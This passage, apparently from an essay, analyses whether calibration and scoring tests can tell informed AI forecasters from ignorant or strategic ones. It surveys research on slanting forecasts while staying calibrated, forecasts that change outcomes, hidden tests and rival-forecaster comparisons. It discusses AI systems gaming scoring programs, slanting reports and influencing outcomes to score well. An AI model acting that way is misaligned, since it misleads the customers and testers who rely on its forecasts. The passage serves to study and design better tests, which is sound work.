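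METR's tasks were in software, where a model can sometimes satisfy a scoring program without doing the work. A forecast of next month's oil price is scored against the actual price, which is much harder to fake. A model could still exploit badly specified questions, answers that leak into tests on old data, or outcomes that the forecast itself can influence. METR's result makes it more plausible that a model trained to score well will exploit such a weakness if it finds one, but it isn't evidence that a model could do well on hundreds of varied questions without knowing anything about them.

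### Slanting the truth without losing calibration

An informed forecaster can also be strategic. It can easily pass the test, but it may want something besides the customer's good opinion. For example, a financial analyst may earn a commission whenever a client buys.

Suppose an asset has an 80% chance of rising on half of all days and a 20% chance on the other half. The analyst knows which days are which, and the client buys whenever the forecast is 50% or more. An honest analyst says 80% or 20%, and the client buys on half the days. A dishonest one says 50% every day. The asset rises on half of all days, so these forecasts are perfectly calibrated, and the client buys every day. If each purchase makes $1 when the asset rises and loses $1 when it falls, the client makes an average of 30 cents a day with the honest forecasts and nothing with the dishonest ones.

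*Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (Jain and Perchet, 2026) works out exactly how far an expert can do this while remaining calibrated. In its model, the client knows nothing about the process being forecast and checks the expert's calibration every day. If the record is good enough, the client trusts the day's forecast and takes the best action given it. If it isn't, the expert is penalized. Jain and Perchet assume that the penalty is large and that the process is stationary and ergodic, which means roughly that its patterns don't change over time and that a long enough record reveals them.

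They prove that in the long run the expert can produce any "mean-preserving contraction" of the truthful forecasts, and nothing else. (Strictly, the proof that the expert can produce one covers contractions with finitely many different forecasts.) To make such a contraction, the expert mixes some days that have one true probability with some days that have another, and announces the average for the whole mixture. Suppose the true probability is pᵢ on a share λᵢ of days, and the expert announces fⱼ on a fraction Gᵢⱼ of those days. The forecasts are calibrated if, for every j,

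fⱼ = (sum over i of λᵢ × Gᵢⱼ × pᵢ) / (sum over i of λᵢ × Gᵢⱼ).

The right-hand side is how often the event happens on the days when the expert says fⱼ.

The analyst can also mix only some of the days. If the client in the example buys only at 60% or more, saying 50% no longer gets the client to buy. The analyst can instead say 60% on all of the 80% days and on half of the 20% days, and truthfully say 20% on the rest. The "60%" days then make up three quarters of all days, and the asset rises on 0.45/0.75 = 60% of them. The client buys on 75% of days, compared with 50% under honest advice. An analyst who knows only that the asset rises half the time can stay calibrated by always saying 50%, but then the client never buys.

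Jain and Perchet conclude that an expert doesn't need information to be calibrated, but can use it to gain more by slanting forecasts. This is worrying for anyone relying on a superhuman system, because the more the system knows, the more ways it has to slant its forecasts while staying calibrated.

In another of their examples, a financial platform forecasts whether the market will be in a good state. The platform knows the true probability, which is always either 5% or 95%. Precise forecasts are good for its reputation, but vague ones keep users on the site longer as they look for more information. For some weightings of these two aims, the platform does best by announcing 15% and 85% instead. It announces 15% on most of the 5% days and on one in nine of the 95% days, so the market is in a good state after 15% of those forecasts. Likewise, it announces 85% on most of the 95% days and on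 one in nine of the 5% days. Its forecasts therefore remain perfectly calibrated in the long run.

Calibration stops an expert from exaggerating. The platform would like to announce 0% and 100%, but those forecasts would soon be wrong too often to pass the test. A Brier score is worse at catching exaggeration but better at catching forecasts blurred towards 50%. Jain and Perchet give an example with ten days of weather, in which each day has an 80% chance of being like the day before. Honest forecasts of 80% and 20% pass their calibration test, as do blurred forecasts of 60% and 40%, while overconfident forecasts of 100% and 0% fail. The Brier scores, where lower is better, are 0.16, 0.24 and 0.20 respectively, so the blurred forecasts pass the calibration test despite being the least accurate.

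A tester can therefore detect blurring from accuracy only if they know how accurate an honest expert would have been. Otherwise, 0.24 looks like the record of someone with a little skill at a hard subject. The tester can also catch the expert by finding any fact that separates the mixed days. Noticing that rain tends to follow rain, and checking calibration separately on rainy and dry mornings, would be enough here. Such a fact may be hard to find when the system knows far more than its customers do.

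There is no evidence that any AI forecasting system adjusts its forecasts to pass the test. But even if the language model answers honestly, a company could do this by adding a few lines of code that change the answers before the customer sees them. Developers already make legitimate statistical corrections at that stage.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecaster can also improve its score by changing what happens. The theory of proper scoring rules, which reward honest reports, normally assumes that forecasters can't affect the outcome. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) quotes McCarthy stating this assumption in a 1956 paper. The assumption is reasonable for forecasts of rain, but not for a widely read forecast about a bank, because the forecast could lead customers to withdraw their money.

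Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers withdraw their money if the forecast alarms them. If the AI announces a probability p, the chance of a run becomes

f(p) = p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1) × (p − 0.6) × (p − 0.9).

An honest forecast is one that is still correct after people have reacted to it, so that f(p) = p. Here there are three honest forecasts, 10%, 60% and 90%. The formula also gives the expected Brier score for each announcement:

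| Announced chance of a run | Resulting chance of a run | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

The AI gets its best score by announcing that a run is certain. This forecast is inaccurate, because the chance of a run after the announcement is 94.6%. It also very probably ruins a bank that would have had a 90% chance of avoiding a run if the AI had said 10%. The AI benefits because forecasters can get better Brier scores when outcomes are more predictable, and here its forecast can make the outcome more predictable.

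Weaker influence produces smaller errors. Suppose the honest forecast is 80%, and each percentage point added to the forecast raises the true chance by a fifth of a point. The system then gets its best score by forecasting 90%, which makes the true chance 82%. Its expected Brier score improves only from 0.160 to 0.154, but the customer gets a forecast that is 8 points too high.

Oesterheld and colleagues show that no choice of scoring rule fully solves the problem, because for every strictly proper rule there are cases in which the only honest forecast doesn't get the best score. On yes-or-no questions with a known limit on the forecaster's influence, some rules bring the best-scoring forecast as close to accurate as the tester likes. But these rules penalize the same mistake vastly more at some probabilities than at others, so a system trained on them might learn to be careful near 67% and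 careless near 50%. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can guarantee arbitrarily small errors. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, reaches the same negative conclusion about ordinary proper rules, but finds a simple class of rules that removes the incentive to misreport in a model where the user can also audit.

Changing the training helps more. The builder can compare each forecast with the outcome and adjust the forecast towards it, without giving the forecaster credit for influencing the outcome. Under suitable conditions, repeating this leads to an honest forecast, but there may be several honest forecasts it could reach. In the bank example, a forecaster that starts at 20% will move down to 10%, which is honest, and one that starts at 70% will move up to 90%, which is also honest but causes a bank run.

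Training on questions that have already resolved can't reward a system for influencing outcomes, because a new forecast can't change an old outcome. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) raises the possibility that a system trained entirely on history might still learn the general aim of scoring well, without anyone designing it to, and might pursue that aim by influencing events once it is in use and knows that it can. For now, a system can't influence the outcomes of most forecasting questions. A bot in a Metaculus tournament, for example, has no real influence on how many cars Tesla delivers. But a system that many hedge funds trade on might influence prices, and its record would then partly measure that influence.

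### How far proper scoring rules reach

The usual reply to worries about strategic forecasting is that developers can train a system on a proper scoring rule. If an event has true probability q and the forecaster says r, the expected Brier score is

q(1 − q) + (r − q)².

*Screening of Informed and Uninformed Experts* (Barreras and Riascos, 2016) proves a version of this for any number of outcomes. The forecaster cannot control the first term. The second is the squared distance between the forecast and the truth, q, so reporting q makes it zero.

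This is a strong reply for the language model itself. Training on such a score favours versions that find out more and report it accurately, which is what a customer wants. The training does select for passing the test, but a model passes this test by being right. The reply applies directly only to questions that somebody will score. Whether the honesty carries over to other questions is a separate problem.

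The penalty for slight dishonesty is also very small, because it grows with the square of the error. A forecast that is 5 percentage points too high worsens the expected Brier score by 0.0025, and one that is 1 point too high worsens it by 0.0001. Almost any outside interest in the customer's decision would outweigh that. A small bias is also hard to detect in the record. On questions with a true probability near 50%, a tester needs about 620 independent questions with the same 5-point bias to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level.

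The rule also works only on whoever is trying to get a good score. A language model in training may be doing that, but the company that sells its forecasts earns money from customers, who look at rankings and press reports. Even an honest model doesn't protect customers if the company has a reason to change its answers. A customer could partly solve this by paying the company according to a proper score on the customer's own questions. The company would then have a reason to leave honest answers alone, unless it had more to gain from what the customer did with them.

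### How far hidden tests reach

The tester could also keep the test secret from the forecaster. This achieves very little if the forecaster knows the odds with which the tester picks among several tests. In *A nonmanipulable test*, Olszewski and Sandroni prove two results about that case that seem to conflict. They describe a way of choosing a sequential test at random such that, whatever strategy the forecaster uses, the chosen test is almost certain to have some sequences of outcomes on which that strategy fails. Yet they also prove that the forecaster has a strategy that will probably pass, whichever sequence occurs.

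A much cruder test shows how both can be true. The tester secretly writes down a random sequence of ten wet and dry days, and fails the forecaster if the actual weather matches it exactly. Whatever the tester writes, one sequence of weather is certain to make the forecaster fail. But whatever the weather turns out to be, the chance that the tester wrote down that sequence is only 1 in 1,024. The forecaster would be likely to fail only if the weather depended on what the tester wrote. Olszewski and Sandroni conclude that choosing sequential tests at random doesn't screen out ignorant forecasters, provided that the forecasters know the odds of each test being chosen.

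Secrecy does help when the forecaster has no idea what the tester might do, since no single strategy passes every sequential test. The tester could, for example, invent a new check that the forecaster couldn't have expected. But a tester who invents checks after seeing the outcomes can fail anybody. If an informed forecaster has a 5% chance of failing each of twenty independent checks, it has a 64% chance of failing at least one. The tester should therefore choose the check in advance and leave a sealed copy with someone both sides trust.

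Hidden tests are most useful against developers who tune their systems to a particular score. A bot maker who didn't know how Metaculus scored numeric questions would have had much less reason to put spikes on whole numbers. The tester can keep the scoring rule secret without contradicting the first reply by promising that the rule is strictly proper. A proper rule can encourage honesty only if the forecaster knows that it is proper, but the forecaster doesn't need to know which rule it is. Honest reporting gets the best expected score under every strictly proper rule, so a forecaster who can't influence the outcome still has a reason to be honest and has no specific formula to exploit.

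The tester can also hide which questions count. A customer who buys a thousand forecasts a year could secretly choose a hundred to score, so the system and its developer would have to treat every question as a possible test. If only one question in ten counts, the expected penalty for a slanted answer falls to a tenth, so the payment for accuracy on the scored questions has to be ten times as large to have the same effect. Language models' ability to recognise tests is less of a threat here, because a question about the oil price looks the same whether or not anyone will score it, though a model could tell that a question about 2100 won't be scored any time soon.

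## Whether the deception is too hard to compute

A forecaster that knows the test still has to compute forecasts that will pass it, and Premise 3 assumes that it can. A record of 100 days has 2¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, or about 10³⁰, so no computer could find the strategy in Sandroni's theorem by writing out the whole game against Nature and solving it. If there is no shortcut, an ignorant forecaster will fail the test because it can't find the passing strategy, even though one exists.

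Fortnow and Vohra looked for tests without a shortcut. They measured difficulty by how fast a program's running time grows as the record gets longer. A program runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the record's length. For example, if the running time grows as the cube of the length, doubling the record makes the program take eight times as long. Computer scientists treat polynomial time as a rough boundary of what is practical.

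### Running the forecaster's own program

Fortnow and Vohra's first result is that for any forecaster there is a test, somewhat costlier to run than the forecaster itself, that passes the truth and that the forecaster fails on some process. For a forecaster that uses no dice, the test works like this:

1. The tester runs a copy of the forecaster's program. For each day the tester writes down the outcome that the program considers less likely, feeds it back as though it had happened, and goes on to the next day.
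2. After five days the tester has a sequence to which the program gives a probability of at most (1/2)⁵, about 3%.
3. The tester now watches the real weather. Everyone passes unless the weather follows the written sequence exactly and their forecasts gave that sequence a probability below 5%.

An informed forecaster fails only if a sequence with a true probability below 5% occurs, so its risk of failing is below 5% for any process. But if the process is certain to produce the written sequence, the copied program will fail.

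If it rains on the first day, the program that balanced a running error with forecasts of 0, 0.5 or 1 gives rain a 100% chance on the second, so the tester writes down "dry". The program then gives rain a 0% chance, and the tester writes down "wet". Repeating this produces the sequence wet, dry, wet, dry, wet, to which the program gives a probability of zero. Its average forecast over those five days is still within 10 percentage points of the frequency of rain, as the strategy guarantees.

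Fortnow and Vohra extend this to a single test that works against every program below a given running time. The tester numbers all such programs and chooses the first day's outcome to go against the forecast of program 1, the next two days' against programs 1 and 2 in turn, the next three days' against programs 1, 2 and 3, and so on. The fifth outcome chosen against program 1 comes on day 11, but the fifth against program 1,000 comes on day 504,506, after nearly 1,400 years.

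A tester needs more computing power than the forecaster to do any of this, and a human testing a superhuman system will usually have less. A tester who had the system's program and could rent the same computers might be able to afford it, since forecasts cost only a few dollars each. But the program would fail the test only if the real weather contradicted it every day, so an ignorant forecaster passes on at least 31 of the 32 possible five-day sequences.

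### The factoring test

The second result doesn't need a powerful tester, because it uses a task that is hard to do but easy to check. A computer can multiply two large primes in an instant, but nobody knows a quick way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from their product. Much commercial encryption relies on this difficulty.

The tester treats wet and dry days as binary digits. The first few digits spell a number and the rest spell a proposed list of its prime factors, largest first. (The full version also states how often each prime occurs.) Here are ten days of weather:

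| Days | Weather | Binary | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | wet, wet, wet, wet | 1111 | 15 |
| 5–7 | wet, dry, wet | 101 | 5 |
| 8–10 | dry, wet, wet | 011 | 3 |

Both 5 and 3 are prime and their product is 15, so the factorisation is correct. The tester then multiplies the probabilities that the forecaster gave to the actual weather on days 5 to 10. The result is the probability that the forecaster gave to these factors after seeing the 15. If this probability is below ε, the forecaster fails. If the weather doesn't encode a correct factorisation, every forecaster passes.

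If ε is 5%, someone who said 50% on each of the six days fails, because they gave the factors a probability of only 1/64, or 1.6%. Someone who gave the actual weather 61% each day just passes, because they gave the factors 5.2%.

To see that this test passes the truth, suppose that the process produces the first number m with probability pₘ, and then the correct factors of m with probability qₘ. An informed forecaster announces forecasts that multiply to qₘ, so it can fail only on numbers for which qₘ is below ε. Its total risk of failing is

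sum of pₘ × qₘ, over all m with qₘ < ε,

which is at most ε, because the pₘ add up to at most 1. If the weather is a series of fair coin flips, for instance, an informed forecaster will fail whenever 15 comes up followed by its factors, but the chance of that is only 1 in 1,024.

Now suppose that an ignorant forecaster could pass this test on every sequence. Someone who wanted to factor a 600-digit number could use the forecaster to do it:

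1. Feed it the number's binary digits as though they were the weather so far.
2. Ask for the next forecast, draw "wet" or "dry" at random with that probability, and feed the result back. Continue until the digits spell a list of factors.
3. Multiply the factors. If the product is wrong, start again.

The forecaster passes on the sequence that contains the correct factors, so it must give them a probability of at least 5% once it has seen the number. Each attempt therefore has at least a 5% chance of success, and the chance that at least one of 59 attempts succeeds is more than 95%. A similar argument covers forecasters that make random choices. An ignorant forecaster that always passed in polynomial time would therefore provide a fast way to factor numbers, and most cryptographers think there isn't one.

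However, a program that can factor can pass this test on every sequence without any knowledge of the weather. After seeing the first number, it can put most of its probability on the correct factors. Passing is therefore evidence of computing power rather than knowledge about the process.

### Harder problems

Factoring may not stay hard, since a large quantum computer could do it quickly. Fortnow and Vohra's third result uses PSPACE-hard problems, which are probably much harder. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem, however long it takes. One example is working out which player can force a win from a given position in the game Hex, on a board of any size. A problem is PSPACE-hard if a quick way to solve it would give a quick way to solve every problem in PSPACE.

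The tester can't check the answers to such problems directly, but can use an interactive proof, in which a "verifier" with limited computing power puts random questions to a "prover" with unlimited power. A colour-blind man, for example, can check a friend's claim that two balls differ in colour. He hides the balls behind his back, randomly decides whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. A friend who saw no difference would have about a one in a million chance of answering correctly twenty times in a row. Adi Shamir proved that every problem in PSPACE has an interactive proof.

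In Fortnow and Vohra's test, the weather spells out a problem of length n, followed by a prover's answers and a verifier's questions. A forecaster fails if three things are all true:

- The verifier would have accepted the answers.
- The forecaster gave each of the verifier's questions a tiny probability, as it should if they were random.
- The forecaster gave the prover's answers, taken together, a probability of at most 1/n.

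If the questions are hard to predict, there is almost always at most one set of answers that the verifier would accept. If an informed forecaster gives those answers a probability of at most 1/n, they will therefore seldom occur, and the forecaster will seldom fail. An ignorant forecaster that passes the test on every sequence must give the right answers a probability above 1/n when the questions are random. Someone could then draw answers from its forecasts, as in the factoring example, and convince the verifier about once in every n attempts. That would be a practical way to solve every problem in PSPACE.

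### Whether real events are this hard

Fortnow and Vohra concluded in 2006 that Sandroni's theorem has "little relevance" to testing practical forecasting algorithms. In their summary of the version published in 2009, they claim only that no efficient forecaster can be sure of fooling their test on every possible sequence of outcomes. This more cautious claim is better, because if the weather data never encode a correct factorisation, every forecaster passes the factoring test and the tester learns nothing.

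Fortnow and Vohra do offer one process that is easy to produce. Someone picks two large primes at random, publishes their product, and then publishes the primes. But an expert who knows exactly how this process works, and has an ordinary computer, would fail the test nearly every time, because they can't work out the primes from the product and so give them almost no probability. The test still passes an informed forecaster, who by definition announces the correct probabilities given everything published so far, however long those take to compute. Hu and Shmaya (2013) acknowledge in *Expressible inspections* that they make the same assumption, so their true expert has unlimited computing power while their false expert may not.

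*Can theories be tested?* (Chung, Lui and Pass, 2013) limits Nature's computing power too. It proves that if Nature runs in polynomial time, an ignorant forecaster that also runs in polynomial time can, with high probability, pass any polynomial-time test that informed forecasters pass. The random primes example is compatible with this if the theorem covers only processes whose next probability someone could quickly compute from past outcomes, because nobody can do that for the primes after their product has appeared.

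Computational difficulty can therefore protect a tester only when the true probabilities are too hard to compute, and in that case a real expert may fail the test along with the ignorant forecaster. Nobody knows whether the true probabilities for elections and oil prices are that hard to compute. If they are, no AI forecasting system can be informed in the theorem's sense, because it couldn't compute them.

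Ordinary calibration tests take little computation to pass on any sequence of outcomes. According to Hu and Shmaya, researchers have found a polynomial-time strategy for passing each of them. Hu and Shmaya also describe a simple test that a simple strategy can pass. The forecaster gets a penalty point when the forecast and the outcome fall on opposite sides of 50%, and a credit otherwise. It fails if its penalties exceed its credits by more than a small fraction of the number of days.

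An ignorant forecaster can pass by saying only 25% or 75%. For each forecast, it counts penalties minus credits, treating a negative count as zero. If the count for 75% is zero, it says 75%. Otherwise it chooses at random, saying each forecast with probability proportional to the other's count. With counts of 3 for 75% and 1 for 25%, it says 25% three quarters of the time. After 10,000 days, its penalties exceed its credits by at most about 141 on average, or 1.4% of the days, whatever the weather does. Any developer could write this method in a few lines of code, so Premise 3 is true of tests like this one.

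### Tests with no end date

Hu and Shmaya's main results concern how much computing power it takes to pass any sequential test that a computer program can carry out. If the test has a fixed end date, some program can always pass it. There are finitely many possible sequences and, with rounded probabilities, finitely many strategies, so a computer could find one that works by trying them all. For most tests that aren't very short, the search would take far too long to be practical.

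If the test has no end date, there may be no such program. Hu and Shmaya construct a single test that a forecaster who knows the true probabilities passes with probability 1−ε. For every strategy a computer can carry out, even with unlimited time and memory, there is a computable process under which the strategy fails the test with probability above 1−ε. The tester doesn't need a powerful computer, because a modified version of the test runs in polynomial time by delaying its verdicts.

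A forecaster with more power than any computer could still pass. No computer can solve the halting problem, which is the problem of determining whether any given program will stop or run forever. Hu and Shmaya prove that a forecaster who could solve it would have a strategy for passing any test that a program can carry out, with a risk of failing only slightly above ε.

In theory, Hu and Shmaya's test defeats Premise 3 for every AI system, since they all run on computers. But its construction resembles that of Fortnow and Vohra's first test. It uses a list of all possible programs and, for each program, a sequence of outcomes to which that program assigns a very low probability. With ε at 5%, the sequence for program number m is m + 11 days long. A program written in just 50 binary digits may be number 10¹⁵ on the list, which would make its sequence about three trillion years long, and a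 language model takes up many billions of digits. A tester who had the system's program could move it to the top of the list, but the system would still fail only if events followed the sequence written for it.

*On Sequences with Non-Learnable Subsequences* (2008) proves a limit for forecasters that use past outcomes but ignore their own past forecasts. No single program of this kind can stay calibrated on every check that a computer could efficiently carry out, even if the program uses randomness. A language model that answers each question separately is also missing its past forecasts, unless a developer gives it a record of them.

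### Limiting the tester instead

All these results limit the forecaster's computing power. In *Outcome Indistinguishability*, Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020) limit the tester's computing power and ask how good a forecaster has to be for such a tester to find no fault with it.

In their main example, a program predicts each cancer patient's chance of surviving for five years, and a medical board audits it. The board receives either a file with a patient's real outcome, or the same file with an outcome that a computer drew at random using the predicted probability. The board applies some rule that answers yes or no to each file. One such rule might be "say yes if the patient smoked and survived". The program satisfies outcome indistinguishability if, for every rule A that the board is able to apply,

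| P[A says yes to a real file] − P[A says yes to a simulated file] | ≤ ε.

If the rule about smokers says yes to 12% of real files and 20% of simulated ones, the program is too optimistic about smokers.

Dwork and colleagues define four versions, which differ in what the board can see:

1. The board sees only patients and outcomes.
2. It also sees the program's prediction for each patient.
3. It can also ask the program about any other patient, real or invented.
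4. It can read the program's code.

The second version is essentially equivalent to multicalibration, calibration within each of many subgroups of patients as well as overall. A builder can meet it without understanding the disease. The builder starts with any predictions and looks for a rule that tells real files from simulated ones. If one exists, they adjust the predictions in the direction the rule indicates and look again. Each adjustment brings the predictions measurably closer to the true probabilities, so the process ends after on the order of 1/ε² rounds, or about 400 when ε is 5%. The resulting program needs to be only moderately larger than the rules it has to satisfy, however complicated the disease is.

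Unlike Sandroni's ignorant forecaster, this program learns from real outcomes for the same population. Its task is also harder, because it has to produce outcomes that look like those of the actual process. Sandroni's forecaster needs to pass only as often as an informed forecaster would under the least favourable process.

The third version can be much harder to meet. Dwork and colleagues prove that if PSPACE problems have no quick solution, even using randomness, there are processes and simple rules for which no quick program is good enough. This is because the board can use the program's own answers to check it on problems that the board couldn't solve. Suppose the program gives the number of groups of five people in a large network who all know one another. The board can ask it how many such groups of four there are among each person's acquaintances and add up the answers. The sum counts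 each group of five once for every member, so dividing it by five should give the program's first answer.

This helps a tester who is weaker than the system being tested. Dwork and colleagues argue that auditors of risk scores, such as those used in American courts, should at least be able to put their own questions to the program instead of seeing only its past predictions. Asking an AI forecaster extra questions is easy, but few geopolitical questions reduce so neatly to simpler ones.

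### What indistinguishability leaves out

A forecaster can satisfy outcome indistinguishability and still be far from the true probabilities. Dwork and colleagues imagine a process that settles every case in advance, half of them yes and half no, in a way that no efficient observer can predict. A program that forecasts 50% every time satisfies the definition, though each forecast is off by 50 percentage points. A tester with limited computing power couldn't have made better decisions unaided.

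Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, assign losses to a choice like that of Foster and Hart's traveller. Carrying an umbrella on a dry day is a loss of 0.1, and going without one on a wet day is a loss of 0.9. Someone who has only calibrated forecasts does best by carrying the umbrella whenever the forecast chance of rain is at least 10%, and their average loss is then what the forecasts imply.

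That loss may still be higher than necessary. Suppose the true chance of rain is 4% on half of all days and 20% on the other half, and the forecaster says 12% every day. The forecasts are calibrated, and the person carries the umbrella every day, with an average loss of 0.088. Using the true probabilities would reduce that to 0.058. If the person could tell the two kinds of day apart, multicalibration would require the forecaster to distinguish them too. Gopalan and Hu report that multicalibration on a rich enough set of subgroups makes a predictor about as good as any rule in a comparison class, for many different decisions at once.

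Detecting a 5-point bias takes about 620 resolved questions, so checking thirty separate subgroups would take about 18,600, several times more than any public contest has included. The guarantee is also an average over cases like those already seen. It gives no assurance about a single unusual case, such as a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, which is not a random draw from similar treaties with known outcomes.

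What a tester can detect also depends on what information they have about each case. Dwork and colleagues point out that almost everyone's genome is unique but doesn't determine whether they will repay a loan. Forecasts that look faultless to a tester with only genomes might look poor to one who also had bank statements.

A forecaster that knows more than the tester can exploit this. The analyst who said 50% every day to keep the client buying would satisfy outcome indistinguishability if the client could not tell the good days from the bad. The client would do no worse than without the analyst's private knowledge, but would miss out on the extra money honest forecasts would have earned.

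## Setting rival systems against each other

A second forecaster can supply information that the client lacks. Suppose a rival analyst says 80% on the good days and 20% on the bad ones. The client can sort the first analyst's record by the rival's forecasts, and will see that the first analyst said 50% on two very different kinds of day. Premise 4 rules out this comparison because it has the tester judge each forecaster alone, but the premise is false on a public leaderboard or in any market with more than one seller of forecasts.

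### Cross-calibration

Feinberg and Stewart (2008), in *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, turn the idea into a test called cross-calibration. The tester groups the days by the combination of forecasts that the rivals made, then checks each forecaster's calibration within each group. Here are two forecasters over 400 days:

| A says | B says | Days | Rainy days | Frequency of rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
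| 70% | 40% | 200 | 138 | 69% |
| 10% | 40% | 200 | 22 | 11% |

B looks perfect when judged alone. It forecast a 40% chance of rain on 400 days, and it rained on 160 of them, exactly 40%. But if 40% had been the right forecast for the 200 days in the first row, it would have rained on about 80 of them, give or take 7. It rained on 138, so B fails. A's forecasts are within a percentage point of the actual rate in both rows, so A passes.

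In the exact definition, forecasters name ranges instead of single numbers. The tester cuts the scale from 0 to 100% into n equal ranges, where n is at least five. Each day all the forecasters name a range at the same moment, and they see one another's choices only afterwards. Take any combination of ranges that keeps recurring forever, and let f be the fraction of rainy days among the first T days with that combination. If a forecaster's range in this combination is number l, counting from the bottom, it needs

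| f − (2l − 1)/2n | ≤ 1/2n

in the limit as T grows, which means that the frequency of rain must end up inside the range it named. It passes if this holds for every such combination. With only one forecaster, the test is ordinary calibration.

A frequency can't be both between 60% and 70% and between 30% and 40%, so if two forecasters keep naming ranges that don't touch, at least one will fail. Both can pass only if, from some day on, they always name the same range or neighbouring ones.

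Feinberg and Stewart prove that an informed forecaster passes the test with probability 1, whatever its rivals do. The rivals must choose their forecasts before anyone knows the outcome, so they can't group the days by whether it rained. In any group their forecasts create, the true chance of rain on each day is within the range the informed forecaster named, so over enough days the frequency of rain will be too.

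An ignorant forecaster tested alongside an informed one can pass only if its forecasts stay close to the truth every day from some point on. Feinberg and Stewart show that, whatever strategy it uses, it is certain to fail under all but a "small" set of data-generating processes. Without the informed rival, it could pass on every sequence by using the strategy from the single-forecaster theorem.

### What "small" means here

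"Small" is a term from topology, the branch of mathematics that deals with closeness. Two processes are close if they give nearly the same probabilities to everything that can happen up to some distant date. A set of processes is nowhere dense if every region, however small, contains a smaller region with no member of the set. A set is small, or "of category one", if it can be made by combining a numbered list of nowhere dense sets. On the number line, for example, any single point is nowhere dense. The fractions can be put in a numbered list, so they form a small set, even though every interval contains some.

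The processes that favour an ignorant forecaster form such a set because any process on which its strategy passes is very close to one on which it fails. The second process is very close to the first because the two agree for a million days. After that, rain is certain in the second whenever it was less likely than not in the first, and impossible otherwise. Forecasts that stay near the first process's probabilities will then be far from the second's, so the strategy fails on the second process.

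An ignorant forecaster could still be likely to pass, because a set that is small in this topological sense can have probability 1. If someone flips a fair coin forever, the frequency of heads settles at 50% with probability 1, yet the sequences in which it does so form a small set. Feinberg and Stewart use the topological notion because there is no natural way to spread probability evenly over all possible processes.

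By their theorem, an ignorant forecaster can pass on only a small set of processes, whatever its strategy, but that set can include some of the most basic processes in statistics. Suppose the forecaster repeats the range its informed rival named the day before. If the chance of rain never changes, it is right from the second day on and passes. The small set for this strategy therefore includes every coin with a fixed bias. The theorem should give little reassurance to a tester who expects the true probabilities to change slowly.

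### Comparing likelihoods

*Comparative Testing of Experts* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) proposes a simpler test for two forecasters, one of whom is informed. For each forecaster, the tester multiplies together the probabilities they gave to what happened, then picks the forecaster with the larger product.

On days when A says 70% and B says 40%, a wet day multiplies A's lead by 0.7/0.4 = 1.75 and a dry day multiplies it by 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. After seven wet days and three dry ones, the observed weather is 6.3 times as probable under A's forecasts as under B's. After all 200 days in the first row of the table, the ratio is about 750 trillion.

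The test needs no assumption about the process, and it doesn't use forecasts for events that never came up. Al-Najjar and Weinstein prove that if the forecasts differ enough, the test picks the informed forecaster with any desired precision within a fixed number of days. Otherwise, the ignorant forecaster was close to the truth on all but a fixed number of days. Cross-calibration also gives a result in finite time, but that time depends on the process and on the ignorant forecaster's strategy, so the tester can't know it in advance.

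A short calculation shows roughly how large the fixed number is. Let R be the ignorant forecaster's product divided by the informed forecaster's.

1. If the true chance of rain is p and the ignorant forecaster says q, the day multiplies √R by an amount whose expected value is √(pq) + √((1 − p)(1 − q)).
2. If p and q differ by d, this is at most √(1 − d²).
3. After K days on which the forecasts differ by at least d, the expected value of √R is therefore at most (1 − d²) raised to the power K/2. Days with smaller differences can't increase it.
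4. The ignorant forecaster is ahead only if √R is above 1, and the chance of that is no greater than the expected value of √R.

For differences of at least 30 percentage points, this chance falls below 5% after 64 days. For 10 points it takes about 600 days, for 5 points about 2,400, and for 2 points about 15,000. These numbers hold for every process and every strategy, and they also put an upper limit on the chance that the ignorant forecaster will retake the lead at any later date.

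Al-Najjar and Weinstein explain why an informed rival defeats the minimax argument. Suppose Nature tosses a coin each day to decide whether the chance of rain will be 90% or 10%. For someone who can't see the tosses, the correct forecast is 50% every day, so a test of a single forecaster has to pass anyone who says that. But a rival who knows the results of the tosses will say 90% or 10%. After ten typical days, the rival's forecasts will have given the observed weather about 40 times the probability that the steady 50% gave it. Nature's randomising therefore protects the ignorant forecaster only if nobody else can see the results of the tosses.

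Kavaler and Smorodinsky (2019), in *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts*, object that a test shouldn't name a winner on weak evidence. Suppose the true chance of rain on the first day is 90%. A says 90%, B says 100%, and they agree on every day after that. If it rains, B stays ahead by a factor of 1.11 forever, and Al-Najjar and Weinstein's test declares B the better forecaster. A therefore has a 90% chance of losing to a less accurate rival because of one small disagreement.

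Kavaler and Smorodinsky's own test gives each forecaster a rank between 0 and 1:

A's rank = A's product / (A's product + B's product).

In the example, A's rank is 0.9/1.9, or 47%, which fairly reflects the evidence from one rainy day. After the ten days in the earlier comparison, seven of them wet, A's rank would be 86%. A client could choose whose advice to follow at random, using A's rank as the probability of choosing A.

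This is essentially the only test with the following three properties. First, swapping the forecasters' names swaps their ranks. Second, if one forecaster gives some outcomes a much higher probability than the other does, that forecaster has some chance of ranking high when those outcomes occur. Third, a forecaster who is right is unlikely to rank very low. With a cut-off of 10%, for instance, the third property limits the risk of ranking below the cut-off to one in nine.

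Kavaler and Smorodinsky also show that no test can always eventually identify the informed forecaster with certainty. A test can do so within a class of processes only if every two processes in the class differ enough that an endless record would distinguish them with certainty, as it would two coins with different biases.

A high rank doesn't show that the winner forecasts well. In one of their examples, the true chance of rain is 50%, one forecaster always says 60%, and another always says 10%. After five wet days and five dry ones, the first has a rank above 99%, though its forecast was 10 percentage points too high every day.

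### When every forecaster is ignorant

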